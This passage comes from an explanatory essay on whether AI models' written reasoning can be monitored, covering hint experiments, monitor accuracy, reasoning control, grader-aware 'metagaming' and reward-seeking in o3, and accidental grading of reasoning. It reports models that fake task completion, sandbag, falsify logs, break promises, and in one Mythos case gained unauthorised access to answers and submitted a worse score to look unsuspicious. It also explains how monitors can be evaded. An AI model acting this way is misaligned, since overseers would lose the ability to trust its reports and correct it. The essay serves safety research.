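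These percentages depend heavily on the hint and on the judge of the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) used Claude Sonnet as the judge and found that R1 acknowledged hints 67% of the time on average, far more often than Anthropic had found. The rate ranged from 31% for hints that pressured the model to be consistent to 88% for hints involving unethical information. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96% of hints that leaked the grading code but only 24% of those that appealed to its tendency to please the user.

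*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove its reasoning unfaithful, because no step-by-step account can include everything that happens inside a model. This is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a monitor find out whether the model used the hint.

A more important limitation is that the hints were easy to use. Anthropic acknowledged that its tasks didn't require written reasoning and that harder ones might be easier to monitor. The necessity argument concerns how hard it is to use the hint, and a model can copy "the answer is A" in one pass however hard the question is. The argument is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often when the question was harder.

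### Clues that a model has to work out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's experiment with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The questions were mathematics problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that the model had almost no chance of guessing, so if it got one right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

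The 131 clues ranged from simple statements of the answer to small puzzles. In one puzzle, an email described a donkey that ate 3 inches of a piece of pasta and left 8. A reply said to add 4 to the original length, which gives 15. METR measured how likely each model was to solve each clue without written reasoning, and classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if that probability was 1% or less.

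METR also used a looser standard of faithfulness, under which the reasoning passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A model that multiplied the right numbers but attributed them to a dream would pass, because a reader could still see where the answer came from.

In the three models' 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its steps, and those may have been labeling errors. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the reasoning was unreliable even for complex clues.

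METR then tested whether a monitor could detect that a model had used a clue. METR gave the monitor, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. So reasoning that is unfaithful by Anthropic's test can still give a monitor a lot of information.

The monitor also cleared 96.2% of honest runs, but if misbehaviour is rare, most of its alarms will still be false. Suppose a model uses a forbidden clue in 10 of 10,000 runs. The monitor would catch all or nearly all of them but also raise about 380 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

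There are two other reasons for caution. Models usually ignored METR's clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them, which could also have made the models discuss them more openly. The honest runs also came from problems that the models could sometimes solve, whereas the clue runs came from problems that they couldn't, so the monitor may have done well partly by detecting when a model was making no progress on the mathematics.

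#### The same test on newer models

Emmons and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with Google's Gemini models in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Dhoot and Hao repeated their experiment on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). They used questions that each model could usually answer and added hints pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint gave the option directly, while a complex one required a calculation.

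With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without explaining why more often than it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points. OpenAI gives outsiders only a summary of its models' reasoning, so the summary may have left out some of GPT-5.5's explanations.

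The result for complex hints has two possible explanations, which Dhoot and Hao say they can't separate. Models may be unable to use such a hint without revealing it, or they may be less inclined to follow a hint that takes work.

They also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to work out a hint, by comparing its accuracy with and without that reasoning. The need varied a lot between models. OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed written reasoning for simple logic puzzles, but most of the others did not. Most models needed it for hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

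Those multiplications were easier than they look. The hint was the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. For 381 × 350, a model can replace 81 and 50 with their remainders, 1 and 2, and multiply those to get 2. This shortcut may explain why longer numbers made little difference to how well models did without writing out their reasoning. The result still shows that developers have to test each model separately, because a task that forced one model to write out its reasoning may not force the next one to.

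Even when models could work out a hint silently, they usually didn't hide their use of it. Silent use never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type in this part of the study. This helps monitoring today, but it depends on the models' tendencies, which training could change.

### Influences that never need a sentence of their own

A model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer without needing it for what the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* therefore defines increasingly strict levels of necessity. Its running example is a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to detect whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

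| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perhaps nothing | The diagnosis is obvious |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must convert laboratory values in writing but can then allow for age in a single pass |
| 2 | Processing the influence | Age slightly tilts many of the written steps |
| 3 | A run of steps mainly about the influence | The model has to reason about age at some length |

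The main experiment used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and thyroid cases with ten possible diagnoses. The researchers removed one fact at a time from the patient's record and sampled the model's reasoning at least a thousand times with and without it. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then the fact must have contributed to at least this fraction of the correct answers:

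$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 attempts when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 40 when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that information. If the reasoning text reveals what influenced the answers, it should mention the patient's sex as a factor in at least 20% of those 50 cases.

In the real data, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never described either as a factor. Without written reasoning, it would have given each of these diagnoses less than 1% of the time, so the reasoning couldn't have been a justification for answers it had already reached.

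The researchers then checked whether the model was taking these facts into account only at the last moment. They took reasoning written without the fact, stopped it once the answer had settled, and inserted the fact there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, probably by shifting it slightly at many points.

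These results are compatible with METR's, because solving a puzzle takes a series of steps devoted to it. That is the third level, where the researchers expect monitoring to become reliable if the series is long enough. But they tested only harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and their method relies on a somewhat vague idea of which influences are important enough to mention.

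A monitor should therefore be better at detecting an elaborate plan than at detecting a bias. A model that favors its developer's products when comparing software might never mention the preference, even in ten pages of reasoning.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

In December 2025, OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations that covers 24 task environments and uses three kinds of test. In intervention tests, as in the hint experiments, the evaluator changes something in the task and asks whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and the monitor has to identify which approach the model used. Outcome-property tests check a measurable property of the result, such as whether the code cheats.

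OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. It also improved more when given longer to think. The results varied by type of behaviour, and scores were very low on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

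Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The effect of model size is harder to isolate. A larger model does more computation per token and so may need less text, but a smaller model may write less useful reasoning. OpenAI trained models spanning about a 100-fold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability. It found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

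Using the smaller model means using more computation or losing a little ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and a medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern, so the size of the tax is uncertain. A developer that competes on price will also be reluctant to accept it.

During two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. This resembles what Anthropic found with hints, but is more encouraging than the results of experiments in which researchers deliberately left loopholes in the reward. Two runs at one developer can't rule out a decline under more training. They also don't show the effect of direct pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI says it avoids for its frontier models. Baker and colleagues' experiment, in which the penalised model learned to hide its cheating, is still the clearest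 evidence of that effect.

A monitor can also get more text by asking for it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning before the follow-up answer rather than from the answer itself, which suggests that the models revealed things in their reasoning that they didn't tell the user. Follow-up questions work only after the fact, so they suit investigations better than stopping an agent in the middle of a task.

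*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier measure that needs no special tasks, in which a language model grades the reasoning for legibility and coverage. However, Anwar and colleagues found that coverage could rise while a monitor became less accurate.

### Whether models can shape their reasoning on request

A model that can't control how it reasons will have difficulty hiding anything in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) measured this control by giving models ordinary problems with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. In an example from Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the model had to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". The score is the share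 of attempts in which the model followed the instruction.

The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They followed such instructions much better in their answers. They usually understood the request, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced control, and in one small model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also used a program to search for prompts that gave models more control, but the gains mostly disappeared with new kinds of instruction.

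A model could fail to follow a rule about capital letters and still manage to leave out an incriminating thought, especially if it doesn't need the thought for its task. OpenAI treats the test as an early warning and says it doesn't know why the scores are so low or whether they will stay low.

#### A sharp change in GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months, when the score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Forkast. The Decoder had reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, but that was for reasoning 10,000 characters long. Models have less control over long reasoning, so the three figures don't form a single trend.

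OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, confirms that Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol, and reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. It describes Astra's monitorability as "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Comparing the models at the same length matters because Astra might otherwise score lower just for writing less.

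OpenAI notes that its findings on evasion come mostly from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit would follow from the necessity argument, but the set of such tasks is growing. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra can do much more than Sol without any written reasoning, and quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

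Astra's design may be partly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a token. This weakens the serial-computation argument. If the model in the earlier example ran its layers four times per token, it could perform up to 120 dependent steps per token instead of 30. The 300-step calculation would then need to pass through the text only twice instead of nine times.

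Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, instead attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing Astra with Sol can't distinguish between them, because Astra is both more capable and built differently. OpenAI could test this by training two models that differ only in whether they have recurrent depth. The result would matter to developers because they can avoid an architecture but are unlikely to stop making models more capable.

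### Reading the answer before the text reaches it

Researchers can also compare the text with the model activations that produced it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions. They stopped the reasoning at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

The first used a probe, a small program trained to read something from a model's activations. The second made the model answer immediately. The third gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the reasoning had settled on an answer and, if so, which one.

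On MMLU, a set of questions that mainly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. When asked what people meant by the phrase "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and its accuracy rose gradually, along with the text reader's.

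The table shows the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text reader's did. Zero means they improved at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1 fits the necessity argument very well, since its text kept pace with its activations on hard questions. GPT-OSS fits less well, since the gap between its text and activations was still about half as large on hard questions as on easy ones. The measure doesn't count a constant lead, so R1's activations could still have stayed somewhat ahead of its text.

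A comparison across models of different sizes is consistent with OpenAI's. Among R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it, the probe could generally predict the answer earlier in the larger models. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out in its reasoning text.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in the text after the answer is settled in its activations. This doesn't have to be deceptive, since a person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check the alternatives. R1 also sometimes changed its answer for good reasons. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction matched an older version of the language until R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3. Then both the prediction and the answer in the text changed. In R1's answers to MMLU questions, moments of doubt or realisation were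 less than half as common per step when the probe's confidence had been high throughout, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty.

#### Whether activations can serve as the outside check

Activations already provide a useful check on the text for simple questions, such as which answer a model will choose. The probe's confidence was well calibrated, and a probe trained on MMLU also worked on GPQA-Diamond. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. A monitor could also raise an alarm when the reasoning text expresses indecision but the probe predicts an answer with near certainty.

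Checking for misbehaviour is harder. Boppana and colleagues could train their probe because they knew which answer the model eventually gave, but a developer doesn't know which attempts involved an intention to sabotage. If the developer used a monitor's classifications of the reasoning as labels, the probe would learn the monitor's mistakes. Experiments with planted hints or loopholes can supply correct labels, but a probe trained on planted cheating may not detect other kinds.

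A probe can also show that information is present without showing that the model used it. To test whether the model did, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Li and colleagues did with the model that looked for security flaws. A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In *Reasoning Theater*, simple probes that read one token at a time did hardly better than chance, and only a design that combined information from many tokens found the answer. A developer who had tried only simple probes would have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't yet settled on an answer.

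The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judged in January 2026 that methods for interpreting activations couldn't yet provide as much insight as written reasoning, so it advised developers to prefer architectures that still need the text for long reasoning. For now, the better outside checks are those used in most of the experiments here, in which researchers plant the influence themselves or test the result. Activations are most useful for short steps that a model can take without writing them down, but developers also have the fewest reliable labels for those steps.

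## Records from frontier models in training and use

Training can change how a model writes even if the model has no information that anyone is measuring its text. But frontier models often write about how someone might grade or monitor them, and OpenAI's records show that one of them did so more as its training went on.

### Reasoning about the grader

The main evidence is in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote it with Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. They use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a task gives the model.

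A model is metagaming if it reasons about which hidden tests its code will face, or if it follows an instruction only because a monitor might detect a violation. It can be metagaming without concluding whether it is being tested, and even if it is wrong about what the grader (the program or model that scores its work) will reward.

In one test, the model was not allowed to use code for its calculations. It considered running some in its private reasoning, but decided against it because "they will see I executed code". In another, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades. The model reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, but then considered that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions.

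Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through a part of its reinforcement learning that aimed only to make it more capable. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2% to 20.6% on such tests, although the training included no tasks of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily in a test about falsifying logs while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

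The increase also depended on what was at stake. In a test of deliberate underperformance, o3 learned that scoring above some threshold would block its deployment, and it wrote much more about being evaluated over the course of training. The increase did not appear when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. This counts against the idea that o3 had merely picked up a verbal habit. It seems to have reasoned about its evaluators mainly when it had a reason to underperform.

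However, metagaming poorly predicts what a model will do. In many of the alignment tests, o3 misbehaved often throughout, regardless of how much it wrote about oversight.

#### Whether it stays in the text

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The table compares the model at the end of the capabilities training with the released version.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misbehaviour |
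|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not stated |
| Underperforming to avoid consequences | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The good result in the last row may mean that the model learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons. It may also mean that the model learned to work out what the grader rewards without writing about it, since it would then do just as well on this test. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

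Models can suspect a test without writing so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's activations, on its Mythos Preview model and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. These tools have the same weaknesses as the probes described earlier, so the figure is an estimate. Still, the written reasoning would be a good guide to whether the model suspected a test only if that estimate were far too high.

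Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found and manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. These figures exclude any metagaming that the models did not write down or that the automatic search missed.

Metagaming could become more common if developers turn each misbehaviour they catch into a new test and then improve the model's score on it. Because misbehaviour that nobody catches never enters the tests, several rounds of this would favour a model that correctly detects when someone is watching.

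### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reading a model's reasoning can't show how much its behaviour depends on its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of o3 through tests designed to bring out this dependence. The models reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such an action without reasoning about graders. The true share could be much higher, because in some transcripts the models may have reasoned about graders but not taken such an action.

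Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The obvious test is to tell the model in its prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another, but capable models may recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it passed the test even though it was seeking reward. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

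They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though a certain claim about the grader were true. The later test didn't have to mention the claim.

One such belief isn't enough. Suppose the documents claim that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and the model begins to use more of them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too, or it may simply have read a lot about list comprehensions. So the researchers trained two copies of the model on opposite claims and compared them:

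$$\text{grader gap} = r(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - r(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here r is how often the model's output has feature f. The first copy believes that the grader G rewards f while the developer D prefers the opposite, and the second believes the reverse.

If reading about list comprehensions raises their use from 50% to 60% in both copies, the gap is zero. If the model follows the grader, it might use list comprehensions 80% of the time in the first copy and 30% in the second, a gap of 50 points. A model that follows its developer has a negative gap.

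Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training. They used three features of coding style on 14 tests, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. The average gap in the grader's favour grew as training continued, by amounts that varied between tests. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

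#### Breaking a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
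| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to this 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Telling it that graders reward finishing the task therefore changed little, while telling it that they reward honesty removed most of the dishonesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets discuss honesty at length, which makes the gap between the two rates more informative than either rate alone. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

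The late version's honesty depended on what the model believed about grading, so it might not last when the model thought nobody was grading it. A developer who saw only the 9% would miss this and think the late version fairly honest. The written reasoning helped here because it often made the choice explicit.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. A model might also treat beliefs it learned from invented documents differently from beliefs it formed during its own training.

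The researchers checked the method on models whose priorities they knew. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes three copies of an open model that they trained, one to flatter users, one graders and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy favoured. The average grader gap was 86 points for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, and 33 for the same model without that training.

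The growth during training may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by vigji (2026), repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Outsiders can examine every step of the Olmo experiment, but only OpenAI can supply the intermediate versions of o3.

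### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One such pressure may be variety in the training tasks. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

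Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they are spread over ten kinds of task, the model makes 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate trick for each kind. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it makes only ten attempts at each. A habit of guessing what the grader checks can earn reward on every kind of task, so all 10,000 attempts can strengthen that habit in both cases.

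*Physics of RL* explores the idea in a toy model where an AI can score well either by using a skill specific to the task or by reasoning about the reward. If reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then a wide enough variety of tasks makes it win out over those skills, even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes.

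Both conditions could fail. A model that has worked out that the grader rewards a correct proof still has to write the proof, so reasoning about the grader may add little to a skill it needs anyway. The toy model leaves this out, because it assumes that improving by one route doesn't help with the other. Plenty of honest skills also carry over between tasks. One reader of the post gave the example of arithmetic, which varied training should favour just as much as reasoning about the grader.

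Developers who find that a model has learned a shortcut usually add tasks on which the shortcut fails. Højmark and colleagues point out that, if the hypothesis is right, this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly infers what each new grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too. The added variety might even strengthen reward-seeking.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

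A model that attends closely to its grader could learn quickly from a grader that reads its reasoning. Experiments had shown that deliberately penalising reasoning can hide misbehaviour, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later found that they had let graders see the reasoning by mistake.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed the largest case in April 2026, and Redwood Research later drew attention to it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted by a reader of Redwood Research's post, the error was confined to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

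Earlier, a separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, though these came near the end of training, where they may have had more influence. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether preventing this was a priority.

The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. A reward function may receive the reasoning without using it, for example if it only checks whether a calculation is right.

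Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error, if the person reading them knew what to look for. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, a random sample of 100 has only about a one in 4,000 chance of including none of them. If an error affects 0.01% of inputs, a sample of that size would include an example only about 1% of the time. Developers can check for rarer errors automatically by altering the reasoning in many saved attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.

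Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the reasoning of Anthropic's models reveals considerably less of their thinking than that of OpenAI's models. He thinks the main reason, more than the accidents, is that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer, so training on answers also shapes the reasoning. The experiments with output penalties found this spillover in small models.

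#### OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect failures to do this and ran it on its past training runs. The company found that language models acting as graders had been able to read the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

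OpenAI shared its analysis in advance with Redwood Research, which published its own assessment. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the graders concerned scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

- It compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference.
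- It tracked its monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and got the same result. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that put pressure on the reasoning on purpose. In all but one, more samples came under pressure than in any of the released models, and the properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change.

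OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had little effect. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had.

#### What the tests could have missed

The comparison of graders and the monitorability score could still miss rare events. Suppose a training run has 10 million attempts, and graders can see the reasoning in 150,000 of them. In 0.1% of those, or 150 attempts, the model writes that it wants power for itself. The graders mark these attempts down, and the model learns to stop writing it. The 150 changed scores would barely affect the comparison of graders, and the monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning hasn't changed.

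The comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out even larger effects. Graders that couldn't see the reasoning also disagreed with one another when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood Research suggests they might have disagreed about 3% of the time, which would be enough to hide an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

Whether such weak pressure could change a model depends on the scale of the training. OpenAI keeps secret how much training it did, but Redwood Research thinks the amount is so large that even a tiny fraction of it might exceed the training in most published experiments on this question. The review miscalculates that fraction, multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% to get 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 1.5 in 100,000. The argument can still work, but it needs a training run ten times as large.

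OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly address this concern, since they used more affected samples. But they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might stop mentioning a rare goal long before its general tone changes. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed any mention of worrying goals.

If it did, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful act while the model was planning it, because the model would still reason about its actions as openly as before. But OpenAI would have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals. The loss could also spread to newer models, because developers train them partly on the outputs of old ones.

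Redwood Research relied on OpenAI's word for several of these points. It called the analysis reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect the company of presenting evidence selectively.

### A vocabulary of its own

Reasoning can become harder to read even when no grader scores it. During o3's capabilities training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" went from rare to common, and their meaning changed. Late in training, they increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be judging the model from outside the task. OpenAI discovered this shift only after extensive manual reading. A monitor that searched for "grader" or "evaluation" would have missed these passages.

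The negative words in annual reports also shifted in meaning, which may have made them less informative. In o3's case, "watchers" became a better sign of metagaming, at least for readers who knew its new meaning. Some of OpenAI's models drop small words such as "the" and "is", a milder change that most people can follow with a little effort.

Other changes look more like a loss of precision. The same model used "Redwood", the name of the research organisation, for various things to do with deception, evaluation or alignment, and used it more often than "OpenAI". METR noticed the same usage in GPT-5. A reader who sees the word can tell that the model is thinking about something in this area, but not what. The model also used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and sometimes called the same situation both an evaluation and a training environment.

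Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to tell from these passages whether the model believed it was in training or in a test. The model may have had a belief that the text no longer showed. Or it may have had no settled belief, since the difference would rarely have affected its reward, in which case the vague wording would be accurate. Bland passages in the Federal Reserve's transcripts pose the same problem.

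A more serious gap is that in some of the tests, the researchers couldn't tell from the reasoning why o3 had misbehaved. A developer could check whether the text lacked the information or the reader missed it by training a monitor on many examples of one model's reasoning and the actions that followed. If the trained monitor predicted the model's actions much better than an untrained one, the text must have contained the information. If it did no better, the text probably lacked the information, though a more capable reader might still find some.

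### When reports and results mislead

A developer who doubts a model's written reasoning can still compare what the model reports with what it does. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring program during a routine task and then denies it. The developer can establish from a log of the agent's actions that the denial is false, whatever the reason for it.

The log is a good outside check only while the agent can't change it, and an agent that can switch off a monitor may also be able to change the log.

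Models can also adjust the results themselves. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The score it received was believable, and the problem was visible in this case because the model had written down its reason in its reasoning.

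Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, according to Redwood Research, so the accidental grading weakens those claims less than it otherwise would.

AI companies know that investors, customers and regulators will read their risk reports. Redwood Research wants AI companies to let outsiders assess whether the evidence supports the companies' claims about risk, and cites METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage as an example.

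## Ways of keeping text tied to what it tracks

When a signal from text weakens, readers can look for a better way to interpret the text or choose a rule that accounts for expected gaming. They can also compare several texts from the same producer, or try to ensure that producers gain nothing from how their text reads. With each of these methods, readers give something up, usually accuracy, openness or the power to act on the signal.

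### Better readers

García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, used share prices to determine which words count as good or bad news. They ran a program on transcripts of 85,530 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 to find words and two-word phrases that went with rises or falls in the company's share price around the call. They kept the few hundred terms that gave stable results across periods and industries.

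A person compiling a list would probably miss some of these words. "Issue" turned out to be very negative and "momentum" very positive, though neither is in the LM dictionary. The LM dictionary counts "against" as negative and "confident" as positive, but the program did not. Using phrases also let it separate "solid demand" from "soft demand", and "best quarter" from "best estimate".

Basic facts about the companies explained 1.7% of the variation in returns around the calls. Adding the LM words that the program had not picked raised this to 2.1%, while adding the program's own new words raised it to 4.6%. Adding the 48 words on both lists raised it the most, to 5.4%. The LM dictionary therefore contained some very informative words, mixed with many that were of little use to investors. The program's lists also did better than the LM dictionary on annual reports, which the program had not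 learned from.

But if a cheerful phrase regularly misleads investors, a program that learns from prices will treat the phrase as good news. Training it on the following year's earnings would avoid this, but the fund would have to wait a year before it could use each new example.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Positive Sentiment in Corporate Annual Reports Informative?*, by Mehran Azimi and Anup Agrawal, describes a program that judges whole sentences. One example is a company's warning that competitors may achieve greater acceptance in the market and limit its ability to win customer loyalty. The sentence gives bad news even though it contains several positive words.

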